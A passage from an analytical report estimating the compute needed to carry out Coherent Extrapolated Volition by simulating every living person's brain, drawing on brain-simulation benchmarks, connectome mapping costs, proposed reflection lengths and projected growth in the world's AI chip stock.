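| Generic network, K computer | 1.86 billion | 11.1 trillion | Single point | 82,944 nodes | 2,482 |
| Human cerebellum, K computer | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | Single point | 82,944 nodes | 578 |
| Whole human brain, Fudan University | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Single point | 14,012 GPUs | 65 to 119 |
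| Mouse cortex, Fugaku | 9 million | 26 billion | Many compartments | 145,728 nodes | About 32 |
| Whole human brain, LineShine | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Single point | 18,432 nodes | Not stated |

A node is one of the separate computers that make up a supercomputer. A single-point model, such as the leaky integrate-and-fire model, uses one voltage for the whole neuron.

*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes the simulation with the most synapses, which ran on the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen. It reports that the main stage took just under 50 minutes of computing, but not how much brain activity was simulated in that time. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) describes the Fudan simulation, which has half as many synapses. Its cortical neurons receive 1,000 inputs each on average, though real ones can have as many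 as 10,000. Neither model can learn, because their synapse strengths never change.

Progress has still been fast. The Fudan cluster simulated about 160 times as many synapses per second of computing as Japan's K computer did when running the generic network. The K computer figures come from *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), which lists earlier runs.

The mouse simulation on Fugaku, a later Japanese supercomputer, has far fewer neurons but models each in much more detail. *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025), a short account of the work, describes each neuron as a tree of interacting compartments and reports that the simulation ran 32 times slower than real time. The model covers the whole mouse cortex in 86 connected regions, according to UEC (2025), a release from the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo.

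The Fudan simulation also took longer to run when neurons fired more often. One simulated second took 65 seconds of computing when neurons averaged 7 spikes per second, 78.8 seconds at 15 spikes and 118.8 seconds at 30. A straight line through the lowest and highest of these suggests that about 50 seconds would remain even if the neurons hardly fired. Most of the computing time at low firing rates was therefore fixed on this hardware, whereas counts of synapses and spikes imply that it would fall in proportion to the firing rate.

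### From slowdown to FLOP

The cerebellum run works well as an example because it is close to human scale and Zanichelli and colleagues give both its slowdown and the speed of the machine. The K computer could perform 11.3 petaFLOP/s, or 1.13e16 FLOP/s. Each simulated second kept it busy for 578 seconds:

1.13e16 FLOP/s × 578 s = 6.5e18 FLOP per simulated second

Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a whole brain of spiking neurons needs 1e18 FLOP per simulated second. The run used 6.5e18, more than six times as much, for a model with less than a hundredth of the synapses. At this rate, simulating one subjective year for everyone alive (2.6e17 person-seconds) would take about 1.7e36 FLOP, 6,500 times the reference case.

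But this figure measures the computing capacity the run occupied, and much of that capacity was idle. At 40 operations per neuron per millisecond, 68 billion neurons need 2.7e15 FLOP per simulated second. If each synapse received ten spikes a second and each spike took ten operations, the synapses would add 5e14 FLOP. The simulation would then have needed about 1/2,000 of the operations the computer could have done in that time, or perhaps 1/200 if the program took steps of 0.1 milliseconds.

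For the Fugaku run there is an estimate of the arithmetic the machine actually performed. Feng and colleagues cite 7.31 petaFLOP/s. If the slowdown of 32 belongs to the same run, each simulated second took 2.3e17 FLOP, or 26 billion per neuron. Scaling up to a human brain gives different answers depending on what one counts:

- Scaling by all 86 billion neurons gives 2.2e21 FLOP/s. This is probably too high, because 69 billion of them are in the cerebellum and most of those are very small.
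- Scaling by the 16 billion neurons of the cerebral cortex gives 4e20 FLOP/s, but it leaves out the rest of the brain, and human cortical neurons are larger than a mouse's.
- Scaling by the 164 trillion synapses of the neocortex gives 1.5e21 FLOP/s.

All three figures are below the 2008 electrophysiology estimate of 1e22 and at least 40 times the 2025 five-compartment estimate of 1e19. For everyone alive, they give a total of 1e38 to 6e38 FLOP. A computer performing 1e30 FLOP/s would need 3 to 19 years, compared with four minutes for the reference case.

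### Why processors spend most of their time waiting

Feng and colleagues' simulation on LineShine sustained 24.44 petaFLOP/s, about 1% of the roughly 2,200 petaFLOP/s theoretical peak of the nodes it used, so faster arithmetic alone would hardly have helped.

Brain simulations are slow partly because of the work each spike creates. When a neuron fires, the program fetches the strength and target of each of its synapses from memory and adds a number to each target's running total. The fetching takes longer than the addition because a neuron's targets are scattered across memory and only a few synapses are active at any moment, so the processor can't load long runs of useful data at once. Feng and colleagues gained speed by keeping the synapses in the fastest memory on the chip and loading the next one while the processor handled the current one.

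Spikes also have to travel between nodes. LineShine's program ran as about 295,000 processes. Each had to send messages to 19,000 others on average, and the messages averaged 357 bytes. Network links approach full speed only with packets of several thousand bytes, so messages this small would use about 4% of a link's capacity. The program therefore bundles spikes going the same way. Because real spikes take time to travel along nerve fibres, the program also has an average of 76 time steps to deliver a message while the processors do other work. The new scheme made the whole simulation between 59% and 262% faster than standard communication software did.

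Memory also determines the smallest machine that can simulate a brain. The full LineShine model needed at least 4,608 nodes, which together have about 2.7 petabytes of memory. This is within the 2025 survey's range of 1 to 3 petabytes for a human brain. At Fudan, memory also limited each GPU to at most 61.3 million neurons.

Feng and colleagues save memory in a way that would not work for CEV. Instead of storing synapses, they generate them again from a random seed each time a neuron fires, so that the same neuron always gets the same connections. In a test on a small part of the model, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 21.8% of the original. The method works because the model's connections are random draws from a statistical pattern and never change. A person's synapses are neither random nor fixed, so the computer would have to store and keep updating them.

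Communication between nodes also limits how fast a simulated person can think. Engineers can simulate different people on different machines at the same time, but they can't simulate the months of one person's year in parallel, because each month depends on the one before. Spreading a single brain over more nodes helps only until they spend most of their time exchanging spikes. When Feng and colleagues doubled the nodes simulating half a brain from 9,216 to 18,432, efficiency fell from 93% to 71%. At the speed of the Fudan simulation, which ran 65 times slower than real time, the fifty years of growing up that Yudkowsky mentions would take 3,250 calendar years, however many clusters were available. Simulating one subjective year for everyone in 65 calendar years would take 8.3 billion such clusters, or about 1.2e14 GPUs.

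Conversation between the simulated people would add little to this traffic. Robert Freitas estimates that the signals inside one brain carry 1e14 bits per second, while speech carries a few dozen bits per second.

### What the simulations got right

Anton Arkhipov, an Allen Institute investigator who worked on the mouse model, says in *Brain simulation*, a report in the biotechnology news magazine GEN, that researchers can run such simulations "effectively with enough computing power". The LineShine and Fudan runs support this for simple neurons at human scale. However, the largest models have passed only limited tests of whether they do what a real brain does.

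The Fudan model comes closest to simulating a particular person. Lu and colleagues built it from magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans of a co-author's brain, which they divided into about 24,000 blocks called voxels. The scans set the number of neurons in each voxel and the likely connections between voxels, and the program chose the individual connections at random. A voxel holds 3.6 million neurons on average, so the model contains nothing specific to him at any finer scale.

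Lu and colleagues then adjusted the model's synapses until its simulated blood-flow signals followed the real ones from his scans. At rest, the correlation averaged 0.93 across voxels, which mostly shows that the fitting worked. They also had him rate how pleasant he found 30 pictures. The model could not see the pictures, so they fed its visual area a signal derived from his brain scans during the task. The correlation was 0.98 in that area, but it averaged 0.53 over the brain and was 0.35 in the brainstem. They fitted a formula to predict his ratings from his real brain activity. When they applied it to the simulated activity, its predictions correlated with his ratings at 0.575. The simulation had carried some information from his visual cortex to other regions, but it had not judged the pictures itself.

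Lu and colleagues also found that with time steps of one millisecond, the voltages were about 5% off after one simulated second, and the errors tended to grow in longer runs. They judged this acceptable for matching scans taken every 0.8 seconds, but a subjective year is about 40 million times longer than that interval.

The other human-scale models had easier tests. Researchers compared the cerebellum model's resting firing rates with recorded ones and simulated a reflex that keeps the eyes on a moving scene. One type of neuron fired between 50 and 80 times per second, within the range of 20 to 100 recorded in various animals. Feng and colleagues plotted the activity of 5,638 neurons under normal and epileptic conditions and described the differences, but did not compare this activity numerically with recordings.

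A brain model that matches one measurement may fail on another. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a model of part of the mouse visual cortex, with about 230,000 neurons, that reproduced recorded firing rates and preferences for the direction of movement. A later study found that the model didn't reproduce the pattern of electrical currents across the layers of the cortex until researchers changed its connections. Different model settings can produce similar activity, so a match on one measurement doesn't show that the mechanism is right.

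The best-tested whole-brain model is of a fruit fly. Philip Shiu, one of the survey's co-authors, and his colleagues used a complete map of an adult female fly's brain to simulate more than 127,400 neurons and 50 million synapses. They gave every neuron the same simple equations and fitted only one number, the overall strength of the synapses. Of the model's 164 predictions about feeding and grooming, 91% matched experiments on real flies, some of which involved silencing or activating particular neurons. A single GPU can simulate an insect's nervous system.

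This result gives some support to the idea that wiring determines much of behaviour, but it is about flies in general. Scanning had destroyed the mapped brain, so the experimenters had to test other flies. Even genetically identical flies differ in lasting ways, such as a tendency to turn left or right, so nobody could check whether the model had the habits of the mapped fly. No simulation of any size has yet been shown to reproduce an individual's thinking.

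### Mapping one brain

The fly model worked because researchers already had a map of the fly's wiring. Modelling people the same way would need a map of each person's brain detailed enough to show individual synapses. Researchers make such maps by preserving the brain, cutting it into slices tens of nanometres thick, photographing the slices with electron microscopes and using software to trace each neuron from slice to slice. People then correct the software's mistakes, a step called proofreading.

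According to the survey, the cost of mapping a brain has fallen from $16,500 per neuron for the first worm map, published in 1986, to about $100 for recent maps of larval zebrafish. A summary of the survey by Zanichelli and colleagues projects about $1 by 2030. Mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion at $100 per neuron and $86 billion at $1, which is below the $100 billion that the summary uses as the budget threshold for a human map. Zebrafish costs may be a poor guide, though, because human neurons are much larger and harder to trace.

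The largest piece of human brain mapped at this resolution is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. Software identified roughly 16,000 cells in it, and experts needed more than 3.5 hours per neuron to proofread the result. At that rate, proofreading all 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take about 150 million working years. Proofreading the fruit fly's brain took 19 minutes per neuron, and newer software makes far fewer errors, so the human figure should fall. However, it would have to fall a very long way to make mapping a whole human brain practical.

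The images would take up around a million times as much memory as the simulated brain. At a resolution of 10 nanometres and two bytes per point, a human brain needs 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is 1e21 bytes). The survey's website, also by Zanichelli and colleagues, gives 1 to 1.4 zettabytes, which is what one byte per point would give. Compression can shrink the images by up to 128 times, and engineers could delete them after extracting the wiring.

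If 1e15 FLOP/s is enough to run a brain, processing the images from a brain scan would take more computing than simulating a year of the person's thought. A scan at 10 nanometres contains about 1.2e21 points. One subjective year in the reference case takes 3.15e22 FLOP, or about 26 operations per point. Neural networks that trace cells typically use thousands of operations per point or more.

### Mapping everyone

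The table multiplies these costs by 8.3 billion people. The comparison with computing is based on the assumption that a 1e15 FLOP/s processor rents for $2 an hour and runs at full speed.

| Cost | One person | Everyone alive |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping at $100 per neuron | $8.6 trillion | $7e22 |
| Mapping at $1 per neuron | $86 billion | $7e20 |
| Raw images at 10 nanometres | 2 to 2.8 zettabytes | About 2e31 bytes |
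| Electron microscopes working for ten years | 30,000 | 2.5e14 |
| One subjective year at 1e15 FLOP/s | $17,500 | $1.5e14 |
| One subjective year at 1e19 FLOP/s | $175 million | $1.5e18 |
| One subjective year at 2.2e21 FLOP/s | $39 billion | $3e20 |

The world economy produces a little over $100 trillion a year, so mapping everyone's brain at $1 per neuron would take more than six million years of its output. To do it for $1 trillion, the price would have to fall to about a billionth of a dollar per neuron, one 70-billionth of today's price.

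Mapping costs more than computing in every row, including the one based on the Fugaku run. But each person needs only one map, whereas the cost of computing grows with the length of reflection. At 1e19 FLOP/s, computing would cost more than a map at $1 per neuron after about 490 subjective years, and more than a map at today's price per neuron after about 49,000. If the processors ran at 1% of their peak, as LineShine's did, these times would fall to about 5 and 490 years. Simulating everyone for a few years therefore depends mainly on cheaper scanning, while simulating them for millennia also depends on cheaper computing.

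A perfect wiring map would still leave out things a simulation needs, because electron microscopes show which cells connect but reveal little about the molecules that determine how strongly and quickly each synapse acts. Structure may fill this gap, since one group found that the size of a synapse in mouse cortex reliably predicts its strength. Recording the activity of every neuron in a living human would reveal more, but Zanichelli and colleagues think that will probably never be possible. Surgeons using the densest probes have recorded about 100 human neurons at once from a single insertion, typically for 10 to 20 minutes. The survey's summary therefore names experimental data as the main barrier to better emulations, ahead of hardware and algorithms.

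The Allen Institute, a research centre in Seattle, estimated in May 2026 that emulations of a whole fly or zebrafish brain could arrive in three to eight years. It thought a human emulation was probably a few decades away and would need something like an entire data centre for one brain.

Mapping at this resolution also destroys the brain, and researchers do it only after death. CEV extrapolates living people, so with present methods the AI could get a full map of someone only by waiting for them to die or by killing them. For living people it would have to rely on scans like those behind the Fudan model, which average over millions of neurons, and on whatever else it could learn from how they speak and act.

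## How long the simulated people would reflect, and in what world

Researchers can estimate the compute for one brain by counting neurons, but they have no similar way to measure how long a person must think before their wishes qualify as extrapolated. Writers have proposed lengths of time based on thought experiments, and these differ about as widely as the estimates of brain compute.

### From a week to no limit

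Yudkowsky suggests several lengths. His banana puzzle needs a week, and his ideal for extrapolation is a year of sitting and thinking followed by fifty years of growing up. He also wants the extrapolation to run long enough for people to be horrified by something they now find normal, as many now are by the memory of segregated buses. Fifty years would be about long enough for a change like that. His example of an American from 1800 confronted with the America of 2000 suggests two centuries. But history is a poor guide, since moral opinion changed partly because old people died and young people grew up with other views. Simulated people who never died might change more slowly, or in other directions.

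Yudkowsky worries in passing that humanity might outgrow the moral philosophy of an AI's programmers "a few million years hence". An extrapolation meant to anticipate every such change would have to reach that far, though he wasn't proposing to simulate the intervening time.

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have suggested a "long reflection", in which humanity would make itself safe and then take perhaps centuries or more to think before making choices it couldn't undo. They were describing real people in real time, but their proposal is a natural guide to how long careful people think the big moral questions deserve.

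| Length of reflection | Source of the figure | FLOP for everyone, at 1e15 FLOP/s per brain | At 1e19 FLOP/s per brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | Yudkowsky's banana puzzle | 5e30 | 5e34 |
| One year | Yudkowsky's year of thought | 2.6e32 | 2.6e36 |
| Fifty years | Yudkowsky's growing up | 1.3e34 | 1.3e38 |
| 200 years | From 1800 to 2000 | 5.2e34 | 5.2e38 |
| 1,000 years | A long reflection | 2.6e35 | 2.6e39 |
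| Three million years | Yudkowsky's aside | 7.8e38 | 7.8e42 |

The reflection times in the table, from one year to three million years, span about six and a half powers of ten. The plausible range of computing power for simulating a brain while preserving its individuality, 1e16 to 1e22 FLOP/s, spans six. Few people would defend the last row, and without it the reflection times span three powers of ten. The total computation would then still be uncertain by a factor of a thousand, even if we knew exactly how many operations the brain requires.

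Some philosophers define a person's good as what that person would want for themselves if they were fully informed and made no mistakes in reasoning. This definition describes an end state without specifying how long reaching it would take, so it doesn't provide the duration needed in the formula for computing power.

Paul Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) also set no limit on how long the reflection would last. Indirect normativity, Nick Bostrom's term, means giving an AI a procedure for finding out what is valuable instead of a list of values. According to the blog post *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a mathematical model of one human brain would think about the good for centuries and arrive at a rule for scoring outcomes, which would become the AI's goal. Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, did not think this solved the problem of controlling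 AI, but he claimed it was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results.

Simulating one brain for 500 years would take only 1.6e25 FLOP in the reference case, about one sixteen-millionth of the computation for simulating everyone for one year, but Christiano's proposal would let the simulated person create companions. In the discussion under *Formalizing value extrapolation*, a reader compares the proposal to locking someone in a box for life. Christiano replies that the person would have unlimited computing power and would probably start by building very pleasant surroundings and a community to work with. The companions could be copies of the thinker, emulations of other people, or people reconstructed from simulations of worlds like Earth. Ten thousand companions for a thousand years would take about 3e29 FLOP, and simulating whole worlds to find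 them would take far more. Another commenter worries that an AI might "eat the universe" if computing the answer took that much. Christiano's definition allows this, although the AI might be able to reason about the answer without running the program.

### When to stop

Yudkowsky proposes a stopping rule instead of a fixed duration. He would extrapolate until people's "medium-distance" wishes agree with one another and do not conflict with "long-distance" vetoes. He uses "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. A medium-distance wish would take long education and argument to explain but would seem obvious afterwards. A long-distance wish would be incomprehensible to them. If no agreement appears, the AI tries a different order of evaluation, and if that also fails, it concludes that humanity does not want anything in the required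 sense.

Under this rule, nobody has to choose the length of the reflection in advance. The computer runs for a while, saves every mind, checks for agreement and continues from the saved state if there is none, so starting with a short run wastes no computation. But it can't stop at the first agreement, because selves who have reflected longer may veto it. To be reasonably sure that a wish which settled after fifty years will stay settled, the computer might have to simulate a hundred years, which doubles the total computation. Even a wish that looks settled for a thousand years could change later, so no finite run can guarantee that it is settled.

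*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that such a simulation replaces "what is right and wrong?" with "how long do we run the simulation?" People have thought about the first question for thousands of years, but nobody has useful intuitions about the second. The post concedes that a simulated thinker's philosophy might eventually settle, but where it settled could depend on details of the surroundings, such as whether the programmers put the thinker through periodic stress tests. Stopping rules only partly answer this objection, because somebody still has to decide how much agreement is enough and how long it must last.

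Very long runs also can't be checked against human evidence, because no one has lived much past 120. Researchers couldn't tell whether an emulated person of 500 was reflecting as the real one would have or showing a fault in the model. Someone would have to decide, without such evidence, how to stop the simulated brain from ageing and what happens when its memory fills up. Those decisions would partly define the extrapolated person.

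Giving children time to grow up would increase the computing needed, especially for the shortest cases in the table. CEV includes infants, and Yudkowsky speculates that humanity might require a six-year-old to grow into an 18-year-old before deciding what to become next. About 2.4 billion people are under 18, and bringing them all to that age would take an average of nine subjective years each, or about 22 billion person-years in total. The one-year reference case contains only 8.3 billion person-years, so adding this time would multiply the computing needed by 3.6. It would add about 5% to the fifty-year case.

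### Speed

Running a mind a thousand times faster takes a thousand times the FLOP/s but the same total computation. In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, Holden Karnofsky, drawing heavily on Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, expects that simulated people could run faster than biological ones, "perhaps by thousands or millions of times". He also points out that operators could slow simulated people down to save money, though this lowers only the cost per calendar year.

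The simulation's speed matters because living people would be waiting for the result. About 60 million people die each year, so if a fifty-year extrapolation ran in real time, about three billion of the people it was modelling would die before it finished.

| Speed | FLOP/s for everyone at 1e15 per brain | Calendar time for fifty years | Greatest distance for normal conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
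| Life speed | 8.3e24 | 50 years | 30,000 km |
| 1,000 times | 8.3e27 | 18 days | 30 km |
| 1,000,000 times | 8.3e30 | 26 minutes | 30 m |

The speed of light determines the last column. People start to find a conversation awkward when replies arrive about a fifth of a second late. At a thousand times life speed, that delay lasts a fifth of a millisecond, in which light can travel 30 kilometres and back. At a million times, the machines simulating two friends must be within 30 metres of each other. To put all 8.3 billion people within that range of each other, engineers would have to fit each simulated brain into less than two cubic centimetres, compared with about 1,300 for a real one. They could instead put friends close together and let distant acquaintances exchange letters.

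Simulating a single brain runs into similar limits. At a millionfold speed-up, a nerve signal that takes ten milliseconds to cross the brain would have to arrive within ten nanoseconds. Light travels about three metres in that time, so the machine could be no wider than that. Clock rates are a tighter limit on present hardware. At a thousandfold speed-up, a 3 GHz processor has about 300 clock cycles to update its neurons and exchange spikes with the other processors for each 0.1-millisecond step of simulated time. At a millionfold speed-up, it has less than one cycle.

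Measured simulations are far from a thousandfold speed-up. The Fudan model of a whole human brain ran 65 times slower than real time, so it would have to run about 65,000 times faster to get there. Software written for special hardware might do much better, since neurons are slow and most of them can be updated at the same time. But Karnofsky's speed-up of "millions" would require a different kind of machine, not just more processors of the present kind.

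Running simulated people at different speeds is also useful. In Hanson's account, as Karnofsky reports it, managers would speed up or slow down particular teams so that every part of a project was ready just in time. An extrapolation could likewise speed a group through a long argument while the rest of the world waited. The people inside would not notice a uniform slowdown, because it would affect their thoughts and clocks equally.

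### Larger minds

Yudkowsky counts thinking with more neurons as having "thought faster", but neither he nor Karnofsky estimates how many more. Simulating a mind with ten times as many neurons would take ten times the computing if each neuron kept its usual number of synapses, and a hundred times if the number of synapses per neuron also grew tenfold. A cleverer person might settle their views in less subjective time, which would reduce the computing needed, but nobody knows which effect would be larger.

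CEV would also give the least weight to advice from enlarged minds. Yudkowsky says the less a person could understand their extrapolated self, the greater the distance between them, and he wants distance to weaken "do this" much more than "don't do that". The extra computing needed to simulate enlarged minds would therefore mostly produce warnings. In his example, unimaginably distant future selves for some reason put a huge value on cheesecake. That would be a bad reason to fill everyone's life with cheesecake, though probably a good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

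### Repeated runs

Each run of the simulation shows one possible outcome of the reflection, but CEV requires the range of possible outcomes. The number of runs needed to find that range depends on whether the simulated people talk to each other.

Suppose repeated simulations of the same person can reach different conclusions, and the AI wants to know what share of humanity would come to favour some proposal. Running each person once would give 8.3 billion independent results. Chance would shift the share by only about a thousandth of a percentage point, so repeats would add almost nothing to the estimate. They would matter only for learning how firmly a particular person held the view.

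If the simulated people grow up together, their results aren't independent, because a persuasive speaker, a scandal or a chance friendship can push millions of them the same way. Yudkowsky remarks that the programmers' choices, and with them the fate of humankind, could depend on a bird chirping at their window. One run of a whole society is therefore one sample, however many people live in it, and each further sample requires simulating everyone again.

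He gives an example of the precision that might be enough for a first extrapolation, which is 99% confidence that between 78% and 82% of people would agree on something. Suppose the AI wants to know, to that precision, how likely a society is to end up endorsing a proposal, and the true chance is 80%. It needs

runs = 2.58² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.02² ≈ 2,650

Limiting the error to ten percentage points either way would take about 106 runs. It takes about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a disaster that occurs in one history out of a hundred.

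The computer could save a society at year 40 and rerun only the last ten years. Three hundred histories would then take 3,040 simulated years instead of 15,000, but they would all share whatever happened by chance in the first 40 years.

Karnofsky's digital people do something like this voluntarily. They copy themselves hundreds of times to try different approaches to a problem, or to test whether the same argument affects them differently depending on the speaker's apparent race and gender. Copies could also study a philosophical question in depth and report back to the original. For CEV, copies like these might be a better use of computing than identical reruns, because they show why someone's view changes as well as how often.

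### Conversation among billions

Speech adds almost nothing to the data traffic inside each simulated brain, but keeping people available to talk is harder. If the machine cannot hold everyone in memory at once, loading one 2-petabyte brain over a terabyte-per-second link takes about half an hour. People who will not meet for a year can run separately until then, but a family or a workplace has to run together. So conversation requires a larger machine but adds little FLOP directly. It affects the total mainly through the repeated runs, because it makes each run one sample instead of 8.3 billion independent ones.

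### What a world costs

Bostrom thinks simulating an environment for people would take little computing power, because human senses take in only about 1e8 bits per second and a simulator could model only the physics that people would notice. Games consoles give this some support. A console performs about 1e13 FLOP/s, 1% of what the reference case assumes for a brain, and draws a fairly convincing world for one viewer. Allowing ten times as much, to cover touch, smell and a working body, would add 10% to the computing power needed for each brain.

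Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard (2020), in *Probability and consequences of living inside a computer simulation*, reject the inference from small inputs to cheap worlds. The difficulty, they say, lies in computing the right bits, ones that agree for every observer and obey the known laws of physics. Chess has only three possible results, and nobody would call it easy to solve for that reason. They define a ratio, C_Env, of the computing needed for a person's environment to the computing needed for the person's consciousness, so that the cost per person becomes

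brain cost × (1 + C_Env)

The computing power needed then depends on the level of detail. Suppose a person has 100 kilograms of air and furniture around them. If simulating every molecule of a 1.4-kilogram brain takes 1e43 FLOP/s, the surroundings need about 7e44, and C_Env is nearly 1e30. Quantum effects would be even harder to simulate on an ordinary computer, because tracking 300 entangled two-state particles exactly means storing about 2e90 numbers. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard conclude that a workable simulation would vary the detail, using rough physics where nobody is paying close attention and full physics when somebody does an experiment.

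Their argument is about whether our own world could be a simulation, which would have to deceive its inhabitants, including physicists, whereas an extrapolation would not. If a simulated physicist wanted to know the result of an experiment, the AI could look it up or do the experiment in the real world and pass on the answer. Bostrom's side therefore seems to have the stronger case for this purpose, and it is reasonable to assume that simulating the environment would take 1% to 10% as much computing power as simulating the brain.

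Computers inside the simulation are an exception. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard show that when simulated people use powerful machines, the simulator has to do that computing too. If one person in ten kept a 1e16 FLOP/s machine fully busy, the average would be 1e15 FLOP/s per person, which would double the total. Christiano's thinker has unlimited computing power, so simulating its environment would take unlimited computing power too.

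A world that takes little computing power to simulate may also shape people in the wrong way. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* asks whether the simulated thinker should ever be hungry. Hunger makes people less generous and worse at analysis, but experiencing it helps them sympathise with those who suffer. Karnofsky notes that a virtual environment could rule out disease and make it physically impossible to hit anyone. After fifty years there, people might have quite different wishes than they would after fifty years somewhere like Earth. Yudkowsky's definition does not specify which kind of environment to use. To find out how much the choice matters, an AI would have to run both, and each additional environment would require another full simulation.

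Simulating everyone for 50 years, with 300 histories and a 10% allowance for the environment, would take 4.3e36 FLOP at 1e15 FLOP/s per brain. A computer performing 1e30 FLOP/s would need 50 days, or nearly 1,400 years at the 2025 estimate of 1e19 FLOP/s per brain. Rerunning history and simulating the environment raise the overheads factor from 1 in the reference case to 330, and nearly all of the increase comes from rerunning history.

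### Whether running people forward counts as reflection

Some people who have thought about CEV consider letting people live on in a simulated world the wrong computation. They want extrapolation to find a fixed point, a set of wishes that a person would keep under any further reflection they would themselves accept as an improvement. A simulation of people's lives isn't designed to find one. The simulated people could be bullied, bored, flattered or caught up in a fashion, and the result would reflect those influences.

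Readers of *Formalizing value extrapolation* found many ways its proposal could go wrong. One imagined being kidnapped and told to spend a lifetime on a moral question with an obvious answer. The prisoner might become mentally ill after ten years and give the wrong answer out of spite, and a faithful simulation would do the same. Others thought that a person with total control of their surroundings would create an attractive companion and never do the work, or that small early choices about the environment would have large effects later. Christiano's pleasant surroundings and chosen colleagues address the kidnapping case fairly well but do less about the others. He also noted that someone who discovered they existed only in a hypothetical might change their mind about how much hypothetical people matter.

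Yudkowsky's definition partly allows for the objection. CEV is to extrapolate people "as we wish that extrapolated", and he says it may exclude some social forces, such as the search for the most appealing trash television. But nobody has specified which forces to exclude. A rule against coercion, for example, needs a definition of coercion, and people disagree about that definition. Different definitions could lead the same population to different fixed points, each stable by its own standard.

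If the objection is right, the formula's total could be much too high or much too low. Idealized reflection might take much less compute than simulating people as they live through it. An AI could correct a false belief or remove a bias directly, let the person think the change over, and repeat. A thousand such corrections with a day's thought after each would take under three subjective years per person, or about 7e32 FLOP for everyone. Idealized reflection might also take much more compute, since the AI would have to try several definitions of coercion and check that each end point held up from different starting points. Twenty definitions, each needing the fifty years and 300 histories above, would take 8.6e37 FLOP. As long as the method involved simulated people thinking, the compute for each step would still be the product of people, subjective time and brain compute. The number of steps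 would depend on a theory of reflection that no one has yet produced.

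## The computers that exist and the growth expected of them

To finish the reference case in one calendar year, a computer would have to perform 8.3e24 FLOP/s. The largest existing machine is thousands of times too slow, so the most useful comparison is with all the world's AI chips combined.

### The stock of AI chips

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, counts chips in H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia processor that performs about 1.98e15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers. A chip that works twice as fast counts as two. Companies had bought 20.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a combined peak speed of 4.0e22 operations per second.

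Some of those chips were not yet installed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were running if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six.

The stock of computing capacity tripled in 2025. Epoch AI's trend line through quarterly sales since 2022 rises 3.3-fold a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. Growth has slowed since the rush that followed ChatGPT. The capacity that companies add each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, but Epoch AI estimates that it has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months.

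In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. If that applies to the 16 million H100-equivalents sold by September 2025, the total a year later was about 42 million. Adding up the quarters gives a similar answer. Companies bought about 4 million more in the last quarter of 2025, and three more quarters of growth at the 2.5-fold rate bring the total to about 40 million. The calculations below use 42 million, or 8.3e22 operations per second.

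These are estimates, because most chip companies don't publish how many they sell. For Nvidia and AMD, Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes dividing reported revenue among chip models, then using average prices to calculate the number of chips. For the third quarter of 2025, for example, this gives about 541,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips (90% interval 461,000 to 638,000) at roughly $43,000 each. The estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* are most certain for Nvidia, which has disclosed some totals, and least certain for Amazon's Trainium chips. Most of the intervals extend from the central estimate by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. The estimates don't account for chips that owners have retired, which matters little while most of the stock is less than two years old.

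Epoch AI also finds data centres in satellite images and permits, estimates their electrical capacity and works out how many chips that capacity could power. By September 2026, its *AI data centers* covered 86 sites holding an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing. This shows that a large part of the stock exists, but it doesn't confirm the total.

### The largest site and the largest training run

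The fastest site in November 2026 was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI puts it at 1.11 million H100-equivalents and 946 megawatts. Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, draws slightly more power but has about a quarter less computing power. At its peak of 2.2e21 operations per second, Colossus 2 would take about 3,800 years to run the reference case.

The largest known training run, which Epoch AI attributes to xAI's 2025 language model Grok 4, took about 5e26 FLOP. The same computation would give some 16,000 people one subjective year each. The reference case needs about 520,000 times as much. Later models may have used more than Grok 4, but developers now publish little about training.

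*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the compute used to train the most notable models had grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. At that rate, a training run would match the reference case in late 2034, nine years after Grok 4.

### From a century to a year

Dividing 8.3e24 by 8.3e22 gives 100, so all the world's AI chips together, working at peak speed and doing nothing else, would need about a century to simulate one subjective year for everyone.

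Cutting that century to one year takes 6.6 doublings. At nine months per doubling, this would take five years, until September 2031. At the older rate of seven months, it would take until August 2030. The table gives the same calculation for larger cases, including the 2025 estimate of 1e19 FLOP/s per brain.

| Computation | Years of work for the 2026 stock | Doublings needed | Year reached, doubling every 9 months | Year reached, doubling every 7 months |
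|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference case | 100 | 6.6 | 2031 | 2030 |
| Fifty subjective years | 5,000 | 12.3 | 2035 | 2033 |
| One subjective year at 1e19 FLOP/s per brain | 1 million | 19.9 | 2041 | 2038 |
| Fifty subjective years at 1e19 FLOP/s per brain | 50 million | 25.6 | 2045 | 2041 |

The fifty-year rows assume that every simulated person runs at fifty times life speed. At life speed, the reference case's hardware would be enough, but the run would take fifty calendar years.

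If the true stock of chips is 1.5 times larger or smaller than 42 million, these dates move by only about five months. Using 16-bit numbers, which might be safer for a simulation that has to run for years without drifting, halves the speed of the chips and delays the dates by nine months.

Software efficiency matters far more. If simulations on AI chips reached only 1% of peak speed, as the LineShine run did, the 2026 stock would need 10,000 years to run the reference case, and the date would move from 2031 to 2036.

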